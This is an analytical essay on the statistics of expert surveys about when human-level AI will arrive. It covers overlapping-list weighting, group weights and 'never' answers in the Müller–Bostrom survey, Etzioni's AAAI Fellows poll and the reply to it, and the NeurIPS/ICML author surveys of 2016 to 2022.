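Survey statisticians have worked on the problem of overlapping lists since the 1960s. According to *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world*, H. O. Hartley was the first to give a rigorous theory for it, in 1962. He considered a survey that draws a separate sample from each of two lists. The population then consists of people only on list A, people only on list B, and people on both. Each sample gives its own estimate for the people on both lists, and adding the two estimates would count those people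 twice. Hartley multiplied one estimate by *p* and the other by *q*, with *p* + *q* = 1:

total = (only A) + *p* × (both, from A's sample) + *q* × (both, from B's sample) + (only B)

People on both lists now count once in total, however the surveyor divides their weight between the two samples. Hartley chose the split that made the estimate least variable (Lohr 2021). A simpler choice is to set both *p* and *q* to one half. Setting one of them to zero means ignoring one sample's answers from people on both lists, which Mecatti and Singh describe as screening out units that the survey already covers through its main list.

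The statistician Monroe Sirken reached a similar idea while studying surveys in which several households might report the same event, such as a birth, so a simple count of reports would be too high. Ayhan, reviewing this work, explains that the estimate is unbiased if the surveyor knows each event's multiplicity, the number of households linked to it, and counts each report as one divided by that number. Later statisticians applied the rule to lists, giving each answer from a person on *m* lists a weight of 1/*m*.

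Suppose 30 people are only on list A, 10 are only on list B, and 10 are on both. All 10 people on both lists expect HLMI by 2040. So do six of the 30 and two of the 10 who are on one list, which makes 18 of 50 people, or 36%. A surveyor draws half of each list at random, and the samples happen to match the lists perfectly:

| Where the answer comes from | Answers | Expect HLMI by 2040 | Weight per answer |
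| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample from A, person only on A | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Sample from A, person on both | 5 | 5 | ½ |
| Sample from B, person only on B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sample from B, person on both | 5 | 5 | ½ |

Without weights, the share of answers predicting HLMI by 2040 is 14 of 30, or 47%. With the weights, it is 9 of 25, or 36%. Deleting repeated names would only partly solve the problem, because a person on both lists has two chances of selection. On average, 7.5 of the ten people on both lists end up in at least one sample, compared with half of everyone else. Counting each of them once would give about 42%.

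This difference disappears in Müller and Bostrom's survey because they invited everyone on their lists instead of drawing samples. They entered the same form under each group, so two copies, each weighted one half, count the same as one answer. The simplest solution would have been to count each person once, which they could easily have done for the three groups with personal links.

Neither method would have made the total a good estimate of what AI researchers think. According to Lohr, the classical methods assume, among other things, that the lists together cover the whole population, that everyone sampled responds, and that the researchers know which lists each sampled person is on. Müller and Bostrom's lists covered only a small part of the field, 31% of invitations received a response, and nobody knew who was on both the EETN list and another. Ayhan notes that information about multiplicity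 is often hard to obtain. Overlap also occurs in surveys of conference authors, since one person may publish at several venues.

Müller and Bostrom could have avoided the question of how to count people in several groups by publishing only each group's results. Their abstract comes close to this by giving the date for a 50% chance as "around 2040-2050", a range that contains the medians of all four groups. But their tables also have a row for all respondents with a single date, 2040, which is much easier to quote than a range.

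### How much each group counts

The sizes of the groups affect the combined median far more than a few repeated answers do. Pooling all the responses weights each group by its share of the responses, which here is very different from its share of the invitations.

| Group | Share of invitations (calculated) | Share of responses (calculated) | Invitations per response (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
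| PT-AI | 16% | 25% | 2.0 |
| AGI | 20% | 42% | 1.5 |
| EETN | 46% | 15% | 9.6 |
| TOP100 | 18% | 17% | 3.4 |

The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who responded. The two conference groups together rose from 36% to 68%, while EETN's share fell by two thirds. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) also point out in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that participants from the AGI conferences gave over 40% of the responses and predicted the earliest dates.

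Averaging the four group medians gives a rough idea of what other weights would do. The table below shows the results of averaging them in three ways, alongside the printed medians for all respondents.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled median, as printed | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Group medians weighted by responses (calculated) | 2022 | 2045 | 2074 |
| Group medians weighted equally (calculated) | 2022 | 2047 | 2077 |
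| Group medians weighted by invitations (calculated) | 2022 | 2048 | 2081 |

The pooled median, 2040, is seven or eight years earlier than the averages of 2047 and 2048, but AGI's large share accounts for only two or three of those years. The row weighted by responses uses the same weights as the pooled median and gives 2045, so about five years of the difference come from averaging medians, not from changing the weights. An average of medians isn't the median of the combined answers, which depends on how many people in each group chose dates close to the middle, and the group medians don't show this.

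Any choice of group weights must give a median between 2040 and 2050 for a 50% chance of HLMI, because these are the earliest and latest group medians. At most half of the people in each group gave a date before 2040, and at least half gave a date no later than 2050, so the same is true of any weighted combination of the groups. There is a little leeway because the median of an even number of answers is the average of the middle two. The printed figure of 2040 is at the bottom of this range, so changing the weights could leave it the same or make it later, but could hardly make it earlier.

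By the same argument, the median without AGI must be between 2048 and 2050, because the other three groups, with 98 responses (58% of the total), have medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. Including AGI's 72 responses lowers the median by eight to ten years, to 2040, which is also the median of AGI, the group with the highest response rate. This doesn't mean that the AGI researchers were wrong or that a survey should exclude them.

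None of the possible weights is clearly correct. Equal weights give the four groups the same influence, regardless of how many people each represents. Weighting by invitations gives each name on the lists the same importance, but it relies on the assumption that the people in a group who didn't answer had the same views as those who did. It would also make each EETN response count about six times as much as an AGI response. By a standard approximation for averages, such uneven weights would leave the 170 responses with the precision of about 97 equally weighted ones. EETN, a Greek national association, would get 46% of the total weight because of the size of its mailing list, which is hard to justify in a survey of world opinion on AI.

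A later survey provides better evidence that the choice of conference matters. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached random attendees at two large AI conferences in Stockholm, ICML and IJCAI, and at a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague, which included that year's AGI conference. They asked when AI systems would be able to do various shares of the tasks people are paid to do. After controlling for respondents' job, region and gender, they still found that the conference had a significant effect on every forecast. The Prague attendees gave earlier dates and were less uncertain.

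The Prague group's response rate did not increase its share of the sample, however. The group supplied 120 of the 406 email addresses (30%) and 45 of the 164 completed forms (27%). Gruetzemacher and colleagues report completion rates of 50.6% for Prague and 37.5% for Stockholm, but their own counts give 37.5% for Prague and 42% for Stockholm, so the reported rates are probably wrong. If the counts are right, enthusiasts for general AI don't always respond more readily than other researchers. Müller and Bostrom hosted the Oxford conference and announced their poll there, which may explain more of the high response than the attendees' interest in the subject.

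### Restoring the "never" answers

The published medians may also leave out the respondents who ticked "never". If "never" is ranked after every year given, the median of all 170 responses is halfway between the 85th and 86th.

| Chance of HLMI | "Never" answers | Dated answers | Where the median of all 170 falls among the dated answers (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2 | 168 | 51st percentile |
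| 50% | 7 | 163 | 52nd percentile |
| 90% | 28 | 142 | 60th percentile |

Only the date for a 90% chance could change much. If the printed 2075 is the median of the 142 dated answers, the median for everyone is the year by which 60% of those answers fall. The group figures don't show which year that is. It could be as late as 2100, a round number that many respondents probably chose, but this is a guess.

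There is a strong case for including these answers. Leaving them out treats doubtful respondents as if they hadn't responded, and "never" at the 90% level doesn't have to mean that HLMI is impossible. Only seven people ticked "never" for a 50% chance, so at least 21 of the 28 who ticked it for 90% thought the probability would reach 50% at some point but never 90%. That is a coherent forecast from someone who thinks there may be an obstacle that nobody can overcome.

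The printed means suggest that these doubters weren't spread evenly across the groups. Unlike medians, group means can be combined exactly if each is weighted by its number of answers. Weighting the four means by all responses, including "never", gives 2081 for a 50% chance, which matches the printed mean, but 2191 for a 90% chance, where the printed mean is 2183. The simplest explanation is that PT-AI (2247) and EETN (2292), the groups with the latest means for a 90% chance, gave more than their share of the "never" answers, which the means leave out. If the printed means are correct and the total combines all four groups without removing repeats, these two groups must have given at least 13 of the 28 "never" answers. If four came from EETN, which would be close to the overall rate, at least 15 must have come from PT-AI.

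That would fit what we know of the PT-AI participants, many of whom were critical of large claims about AI. J. Mark Bishop, whose comment explained why he had to answer "never", has two papers in the conference volume, according to dblp's *1st PT-AI 2011*. If 15 of PT-AI's 43 responses were "never", only 28 would have a date at the 90% level. The median of all 43 would then be the 22nd of those 28 dates, close to their 79th percentile, so the printed 2080 would be much too early for the group.

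Researchers commonly drop such answers. In their 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any forecast of more than 5,000 years as "never" and removed it because they couldn't analyze it numerically. For the scenarios in which AI can do 99% of human tasks, they removed the forecasts of 15 of the 164 people who completed the form. Including those 15 as the latest forecasts would move the median to about the 55th percentile of the dated answers.

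## The 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows and the reply to it

The weight of the AGI group also bothered critics inside the field. In September 2016 *MIT Technology Review* ran an article by Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". A milder title, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", later replaced it. Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main data on the arrival of human-level AI came from opinion surveys, and in his subtitle he promised the views of "the people who should really know". He then reported his own poll of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society.

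In *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh explains the objection to the earlier sample. He counts only the 29 TOP100 respondents as leading experts in AI and expects the AGI group to lean toward early dates. He suspected that other experts would be more cautious, and writes that Etzioni wanted to test a similar hypothesis.

### How AAAI chooses its Fellows

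AAAI started its Fellows program in 1990 to recognize significant, sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. Members nominate candidates each February, and a committee of nine Fellows, chaired by the society's immediate past president, generally picks five to ten. In a call for nominations, AAAI (2024) also requires that candidates have been members for the past three years or hold life membership, and that either the nominator or a referee already be a Fellow. These further conditions may not all have applied in 2016.

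Many Fellows have had very long careers. AAAI lists 275 people elected from 1990 to 2016, not counting those who appear only on its memorial list, and 135 of them (49%, both figures calculated) joined in the first five years. Anyone elected by 1994 after the usual ten years of work had been in the field for three decades by the time of the poll. AAAI was also slow to elect people who did some kinds of work. Geoffrey Hinton was among the first Fellows, but AAAI didn't elect Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who also did foundational work on deep neural networks, until 2020.

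Etzioni's poll went to 193 people, about 80 fewer than the 275. Some Fellows had died by then, and AAAI keeps a separate list of those who are still members, so the 193 may have been the current members in 2016. If so, the poll left out living Fellows whose membership had lapsed.

### One question and four answers

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), AAAI sent out the anonymous poll on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016. Etzioni gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, under which a mind has to be "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, counting social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. He then asked a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows answered, a response rate of 41%. Walsh names Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among the respondents.

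| Answer | Respondents (calculated) | Share of respondents | Possible share of all 193 (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% | 0–59% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% | 3–62% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% | 28–87% |
| Never | 20 | 25% | 10–69% |

The last column gives the worst-case limits, which assume that all 113 Fellows who didn't respond would have given the same answer. That is very unlikely, but Etzioni had no information about them that could narrow the ranges.

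Etzioni also didn't attach a probability to the date. A Fellow might see a 20% chance of superintelligence within 25 years, a 50% chance of it later and a 30% chance that it never comes. That Fellow would probably tick "more than 25 years", and so would someone certain that it will take two centuries.

### The reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that Etzioni designed a worse survey than Bostrom's and then misread the results. Neither was neutral, since Dafoe was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Müller and Bostrom worked, and Russell was a Fellow who had answered the poll.

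Dafoe and Russell's main complaint is that Etzioni never asked whether AI was a threat. He asked for a date, called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and inferred that people who chose a later date weren't worried. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" and was worried. Bostrom, too, had written that the survey medians put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell point out that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore climate change.

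They are right about this. A post on the blog Slate Star Codex cites past research that found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and thinking it risky, and Müller and Bostrom's results show the same thing. The PT-AI group's median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was eight years later than the AGI group's, yet the mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 35% in PT-AI and 36% in AGI. Only the 20 Fellows who ticked "never" gave an answer that would be a clear reason to dismiss the threat.

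But Dafoe and Russell also overstate their case. They write that Bostrom did ask the people who should really know, since he surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They don't mention that only 29 of the 100 answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. These respondents were also told to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. Müller and Bostrom report a mean of 21% for the two bad outcomes together in this group, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't show how many respondents gave at least 15%.

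Dafoe and Russell also suggest that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. The 75% is the 60 respondents who didn't tick "never". But someone who sees a 60% chance that superintelligence will eventually arrive would reasonably give a date without thinking it inevitable. Those 60 respondents were also only 31% of the Fellows invited.

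In a response dated November 2, 2016, which the magazine printed below the reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about the risk of AI should rest on data and that his article had offered unique data. He acknowledged that he and his critics still disagreed on many details, but he didn't defend the 25-year cutoff.

### Whether "more than 25 years" contradicts 2040 to 2050

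The 25 years in Etzioni's question ran until 2041. Müller and Bostrom's combined median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, just inside that limit, so the two surveys seem to disagree. Dafoe and Russell reply that more than half of Bostrom's respondents gave dates over 25 years away. That is about right counting from 2012 or 2013, when 2040 was 27 or 28 years away, but less clear counting from 2016, when it was 24 years away.

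The better answer is that the two surveys asked about different milestones. HLMI has to match a typical human in most professions, while Etzioni's superintelligence has to be much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. Müller and Bostrom treated the two as separate events. They asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI and within 30 years. The medians for all respondents were 10% and 75%. In the 2023 author survey, Grace and colleagues asked about the same two intervals, but for machines vastly better than humans at all professions, and the medians were 10% and 60%.

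These answers limit how soon Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected superintelligence. A respondent who gave the AGI group's median answer to every question would have seen a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2065, which makes about 52% by 2041 if the probability rises steadily in between. The same respondent would have seen a 90% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of HLMI. The earliest year on the form was 2012, so by 2041 at most 29 years could have passed since HLMI. This respondent's chance of superintelligence by 2041 is therefore at most 90% of 52%, or about 46%.

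| Group | HLMI by 2041 (calculated) | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Superintelligence by 2041, at most (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PT-AI | 39% | 60% | 23% |
| AGI | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| EETN | 38% | 55% | 21% |
| TOP100 | 36% | 50% | 18% |

The real figures would be well below these limits, because in most cases HLMI would have existed for much less than 29 years by 2041. The calculation assumes that superintelligence doesn't come before HLMI and that the delay between them doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. It also uses Müller and Bostrom's description of superintelligence, which is a little easier to satisfy than Etzioni's.

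So even a typical member of the AGI group would probably have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. The most popular answer among the Fellows doesn't contradict the earlier survey, but it hardly supports it either, since enthusiasts and skeptics would both have chosen it. Dafoe and Russell are right that the two sets of results are "entirely consistent", but a question this coarse would have produced consistent results from almost any group of AI researchers.

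The less popular answers are more informative. Only six Fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years, probably a smaller share than in a group of AGI enthusiasts. A quarter of the Fellows ticked "never", compared with only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents when asked about a 50% chance of HLMI. The Fellows may well have been more skeptical, but they were also judging a much harder milestone, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

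Walsh also compares the two surveys by treating Etzioni's question as a request for the date at which HLMI is 90% likely. He finds that they look similar on that reading, since Müller and Bostrom's median for 90% was 2075 and 16.5% of their respondents ticked "never". But nothing in Etzioni's wording suggests 90%, and Walsh warns against drawing many conclusions from such an ambiguous question. Dafoe and Russell also wrote a longer analysis of the two surveys, and they found the results similar, according to a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

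### A different kind of selection

Etzioni's sampling frame does avoid one clear fault of the AGI group, whose members were included because they had traveled to a conference on general AI. Fellows earned their place through decades of work that mostly had nothing to do with general AI, so their views about when it would arrive had little direct influence on whether they were invited.

The poll had other kinds of selection instead. Established researchers choose the Fellows, mostly for work done long before. This could produce later dates if older researchers remember too many failed promises, or earlier ones if they think highly of their own field's progress, but the poll doesn't show which. The Fellows also resemble TOP100, another list of senior and much-cited people, and the two lists probably share some names. Etzioni was therefore polling a larger group of the kind that Müller and Bostrom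 had already included, more than he was replacing Bostrom's experts with better ones.

The wording of the question may also have influenced who responded. Müller and Bostrom had avoided terms in their questionnaire that people already associated with certain groups or opinions, but Etzioni built his question around the word "superintelligence" and mentioned Bostrom and his book. A Fellow who disliked the book could have ignored the email or ticked "never" in protest, and an admirer might have been more willing to answer. Because the poll was anonymous, Etzioni couldn't easily have followed up with the nonrespondents.

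### Walsh's test with the original milestone

A better way to test whether Müller and Bostrom's sample made their dates too early is to ask different experts the same question. Walsh did this in January and February 2017, using their definition of HLMI and the same three probabilities. He received answers from 200 authors at two AI conferences (AAAI 2015 and IJCAI 2011) and from 101 robotics experts. For comparison, he surveyed readers of an article on the news site The Conversation, most of whom were presumably not experts.

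| Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI conference authors, 2017 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts, 2017 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation, 2017 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Müller–Bostrom survey, all groups | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller–Bostrom survey, TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

For a 50% chance, the AI authors' median is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's combined median, which is almost the same as the median for Walsh's nonexperts. The 21-year gap is much better evidence for Etzioni's objection than his own poll, because Walsh asked about the same milestone as Müller and Bostrom. It also goes against Walsh's suggestion that recent advances such as deep learning might have brought the dates forward.

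But the AGI group can't explain the whole gap. Without it, Müller and Bostrom's median would have been between 2048 and 2050, which still leaves 11 to 13 years. Some of the remaining gap may come from the answer format. Müller and Bostrom let people pick any year up to 5000, while Walsh offered six dates from 2025 to 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", and estimated the medians by interpolation. His respondents had also just judged whether each of 70 occupations was likely to be automated within two decades, and considering the difficult ones may have made them more cautious about HLMI.

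The dates for a 90% chance are less reliable. Walsh gives no year for "after 2100" when he explains the interpolation, so 2109 and 2118 mean little more than some time in the next century. His curves also seem to include the "never" answers, which Müller and Bostrom left out of at least some of their averages, and that alone could make a noticeable difference at the 90% level. When describing his method, Walsh reports how many people completed the survey but not how many he invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate for his experts as they can for Etzioni's Fellows.

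## Surveys of NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2016 to 2022

Walsh took his AI experts from the author lists of two conferences. The year before, a team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts had done the same and also reported how many people it invited. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the team's survey of researchers who had published in 2015 at ICML or the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, then called NIPS), two leading machine learning conferences. Another team wrote to the 2018 authors in 2019, and AI Impacts wrote to the 2021 authors in 2022.

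The 2016 and 2022 surveys belong to a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The 2019 survey was a separate project, although two of its researchers, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on the 2016 survey.

### What an author list fixes and whom it leaves out

Conferences publish their papers, so anyone can rebuild the list of authors. The survey's organizers choose the conferences and the year but not the individual names, so nobody gets onto the list by knowing the organizers or by attending a meeting about general AI.

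An author list is also less likely than a list of attendees to include people who don't work in research. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached people at ICML and two other conferences in 2018, they had to discard seven of the 164 completed forms because the respondents worked in jobs such as sales, human resources and journalism. They sent the survey link only to people who had agreed to take part, so their 40% completion rate leaves out everyone who turned them down in person and can't be compared with a rate based on everyone on a list.

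*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, who ran the 2019 survey, analyzed forecasts from 198 ICML authors and 108 NeurIPS authors. Ten people had published at both conferences, so the team counted them once and reported 296 respondents, not 306.

Counting by name gives a student with one coauthored paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory. It also gives a paper with ten authors ten places on the list. If those ten work together and share views about the future of AI, their answers carry less information than ten answers from strangers.

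The list leaves out anyone who didn't publish at either conference that year. That includes people whose papers the reviewers rejected, company researchers who don't publish, and most people in parts of AI with their own conferences, such as robotics. The list also leaves out authors whose email addresses the survey team can't find.

Grace and colleagues acknowledged that the authors they surveyed represent machine learning and not AI as a whole. They argued that this makes little difference to the date for HLMI, because their median for a 50% chance, 2057, was only four years earlier than that of Walsh's AI experts and eight years earlier than that of his robotics experts. But Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI, which weakens the comparison. Grace and colleagues write that a less demanding definition should produce earlier dates, other things being equal, yet Walsh's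 experts gave later ones. If both groups had answered the same question, their dates might have been much further apart.

### The 2016 survey

The team contacted 1,634 authors in May and June 2016 and received 352 responses, or 21.5% (the paper gives 21%). To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, they kept the survey to about 12 minutes, promised confidentiality, offered payment and left the subject out of the invitation. Müller and Bostrom's letter had revealed the subject of their survey, but these authors had to open the survey to learn it.

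Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve for HLMI reaches 50% after 45 years, in 2061.

This is an average of probabilities, so the worst-case limits from the early polls apply. With a response rate of 21.5%, the average probability for 2061 among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11% to 89% (calculated). Narrowing that range requires information about the people who didn't respond.

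The team therefore looked up public information, such as academic websites and Google Scholar profiles, for respondents and for a random sample of 399 nonrespondents.

| | Respondents | Nonrespondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| Average number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |

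The respondents' column covers 406 people, 54 more than the 352 who responded. The extra 54 may have started the survey without giving usable answers, but this is a guess.

Grace and colleagues call these differences small. That is fair for region, where the differences could easily be due to chance, but the nonrespondents had 65% more citations on average and had been in the field two and a half years longer. The survey clearly reached junior researchers more easily than senior ones. This probably had little effect on the estimated HLMI date, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected HLMI.

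Region strongly predicted respondents' forecasts. The averaged forecast reached 50% after 30 years for respondents who took their first degree in Asia and after 74 years for those who took it in North America. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, it took 28 and 76 years. Many of the Asian respondents were working or studying elsewhere by the time of the survey, so the gap isn't simply between laboratories on two continents. The paper doesn't establish a cause.

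With a gap of 44 years, the regional mix of people on the list affects the overall date. If the nonrespondents' regions are typical, giving everyone on the list equal weight would move about three percentage points of the sample from North America to Asia. Treating the date as a simple average, this would bring it forward by 0.03 × 44, or a little over a year (calculated). By the same rough method, a list with ten points more from Asia and ten fewer from North America would give a date about four years earlier, even if no one's forecast changed.

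The regional comparison rules out only one kind of bias. Nonrespondents from Asia could still have expected HLMI later than respondents from Asia, for example, and more data on degrees and citations would not show this. The authors similarly limit their claim to the variables they measured.

### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors and received 524 responses, a rate of 20%. They excluded 214 people who didn't answer the forecasting questions, 12 who gave lower probabilities for later years, and two who entered text instead of a number. That left 296, of whom 289 gave a forecast for HLMI. The HLMI date therefore comes from 11% of the people contacted (calculated).

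How much the 214 missing respondents distort the results depends on why they are missing. A technical error left some questions out of the survey sent to part of the sample, and the team sent a corrected version the following March. People who never saw a question because of this error probably hold much the same views as everyone else. Those who saw it and skipped it may have thought that nobody could answer it, and leaving them out is a form of nonresponse bias. The 214 could include both groups.

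As in 2016, less-cited researchers were more likely to respond, and so were those in universities. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers with their own method, which takes the median of the numbers describing each person's curve instead of averaging the curves, and got 2058. They concluded that opinion had been stable.

But the 2019 survey also changed the definition. Most respondents in 2019 read that machines would have to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is easier than the 2016 milestone. The similar dates therefore mean that forecasts became later if respondents paid attention to the definition, or that opinion was stable if they ignored it. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), this change makes much of the 2019 data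 not directly comparable with the other two surveys.

### The people who answered twice

The 2019 team also contacted all 352 of the 2016 respondents again, using the original definition. They believed nobody had done this before in a survey of AI progress. Eighty-four (24%) responded, and the team could match 49 of them to a 2016 answer to the same version of the HLMI question.

In 2016 the forecasts of these 49 people put a 50% chance at 2062, and in 2019 they put it at 2076. The expected wait therefore grew from 46 years to 57 (calculated). The change wasn't statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 49 people who disagree by decades.

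These answers are still useful because the same people responded both times, so a change in the sample can't explain the shift. If the shift is real, researchers who had been around since 2016 were moving toward later dates, while the 2019 authors as a whole gave about the same date as their predecessors. Newcomers with earlier dates could have offset the veterans' later ones, but the easier definition could also explain the difference.

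The second invitation also provides a rare check on nonresponse, because the survey team had 2016 forecasts for people who ignored the 2019 email. Usually a team knows the age or citations of people who didn't answer, but not their forecasts. The 49 people who responded again and could be matched had originally given 2062, four years later than the 2058 for the full 2016 sample. With so few people, the difference may well be chance. It does fit their backgrounds, since only 14% of those who responded again had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't.

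### A random half in 2022

By 2022 the list was much longer. AI Impacts and another survey team both wanted to contact the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, so they split the authors between them at random. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues' full report of the survey, lists 536 completed responses.

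Leaving out half of the list matters far less than losing 83% of the people invited to nonresponse. AI Impacts contacted a random half, so enthusiasts and skeptics had the same chance of being included, and on average over all possible divisions, the half gives the same result as the whole list. The people invited chose whether to respond, and they may have done so for reasons connected with their views on AI.

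The identity for averages leads to the same conclusion. Halving the list halves both the invitations and the expected responses, so the response rate stays at about 17%. The expected difference between respondents and nonrespondents also stays the same. The bias in the 2022 survey, whatever its size, would therefore have been about the same if AI Impacts had written to everyone.

Surveying half the list makes the random error about 1.4 times as large, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. In 2022, 461 people gave a usable forecast for HLMI. If half of them had agreed with some statement, the standard error of that 50% would be 0.5/√461, or 2.3 percentage points. With twice as many answers, it would be 1.6 points. Both figures are small compared with the possible bias from nonresponse, which surveying more people would not remove.

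The response rate was 17% counting everyone who answered something, 12.5% counting those who finished, and 11% counting those who gave a usable HLMI forecast (the last two are calculated). The 11% is less worrying than the same figure for 2019, because AI Impacts gave each person a random subset of the questions. There were also 202 usable forecasts for FAOL. If nobody received both questions, as seems to have happened in 2016, then 663 people gave a forecast for one or the other, and at least 127 of them hadn't finished the survey.

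| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year of publication | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
| Invited | 1,634 | 2,652 | about 4,271 |
| Responses | 352 | 524 | 738 |
| Response rate | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| HLMI forecasts | 259 (before cleaning) | 289 | 461 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 (easier definition) | 2060 |

The date for 2022 comes from the full report. AI Impacts had earlier published 2059, based on an average wait of 36.6 years. AI Impacts describes the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait fell from 45 years to 37. Grace and colleagues say the date moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Both descriptions are right, but they give very different impressions of how much opinion had changed.

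The 2022 team handled answers of "never" better than Müller and Bostrom did. When a respondent wrote "never" instead of a number of years, the team substituted the latest year that any other respondent had given. These answers therefore move the averaged curve toward later dates instead of being left out of it.

### Why successive surveys aren't independent

Many researchers publish at NeurIPS or ICML year after year, so the same person can be on the list for several surveys. Each survey includes the person once, but it is double-counting to add the 352, 524 and 738 responses together and claim that 1,614 researchers have given their views.

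As with the conference polls of 2009 and 2011, repeat respondents make agreement between the surveys weaker evidence than it looks. How much weaker depends on how many people answer twice and how consistent their answers are.

Suppose two surveys have *n*₁ and *n*₂ respondents, with *m* people in both. Individual answers have a standard deviation of σ, and the answers that one person gives in the two years have a correlation of ρ. If the respondents are otherwise independent, the variance of the change in the average is:

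σ² × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ − 2ρ*m*/(*n*₁*n*₂))

The last term accounts for people who answered in both years. When people mostly stick to their views, ρ is positive and this term lowers the variance, so overlap makes a change in opinion easier to detect. For an average of all the answers from both years, the corresponding term has a plus sign, so overlap makes the result less precise.

With 400 respondents in each survey, 80 people in both and a correlation of 0.6 between those people's two answers, the variance of the change between surveys is 12% lower than it would be without overlap. The variance of the combined average is 12% higher, so the 800 answers are equivalent to about 714 independent ones. Ignoring the overlap would understate the evidence for a change and overstate the evidence behind the combined date.

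The overlap between 2016 and 2022 was probably smaller than this. Even if all 352 original respondents had published at one of the conferences in 2021, only about 176 would have been in AI Impacts' half of the list. If 24% of those had responded, as in 2019, they would have made up 42 of the 738 respondents. The number could be higher if people who have taken one survey are more willing to take the next. Earlier respondents may also have been easier to reach, since AI Impacts found some addresses in the records of the two earlier surveys.

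The 2022 team also gave earlier participants the same questions as before, instead of a new random selection, to compare each person's answers over time. This was part of a separate follow-up of everyone who had completed either earlier survey. As a result, someone who forecast HLMI in 2016 would forecast it again in 2022, whereas a new random selection might have given them FAOL. Comparisons of the same question across surveys therefore include more repeat participants than they would have if the questions had been reassigned at random.

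Surveys can depend on each other even without shared respondents. By 2019 Gruetzemacher and colleagues were calling the 2016 survey widely discussed. Some of the authors surveyed in 2022 had presumably read that their colleagues expected HLMI in about 45 years, and those with no firm view might well have started from that number when giving their own estimates.

The opposite problem is that at least four fifths of the authors the two teams could have contacted in 2022 had not been invited in 2016. Doubling the 4,271 gives a pool of about 8,500 in 2022, against 1,634 in 2016. The selection rule had stayed the same, but the field had grown so fast that most of the pool was new. The nearly identical dates of 2061 and 2060 may mean that researchers hadn't changed their minds, or that differences between veterans and newcomers happened to cancel out.

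### How far the wording moves the dates

The author surveys also measured the effect of question wording, which helps in judging how much these sampling problems matter. The teams assigned different wordings to respondents at random, so differences between the answers are due to the wording and not to who answered. This design isolates the cause of a difference better than any comparison between groups of experts.

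In 2023, after the series had expanded to six venues, Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI using two wordings. The 875 respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording put a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the 837 given the fixed-years wording put it within 34 years. With groups this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

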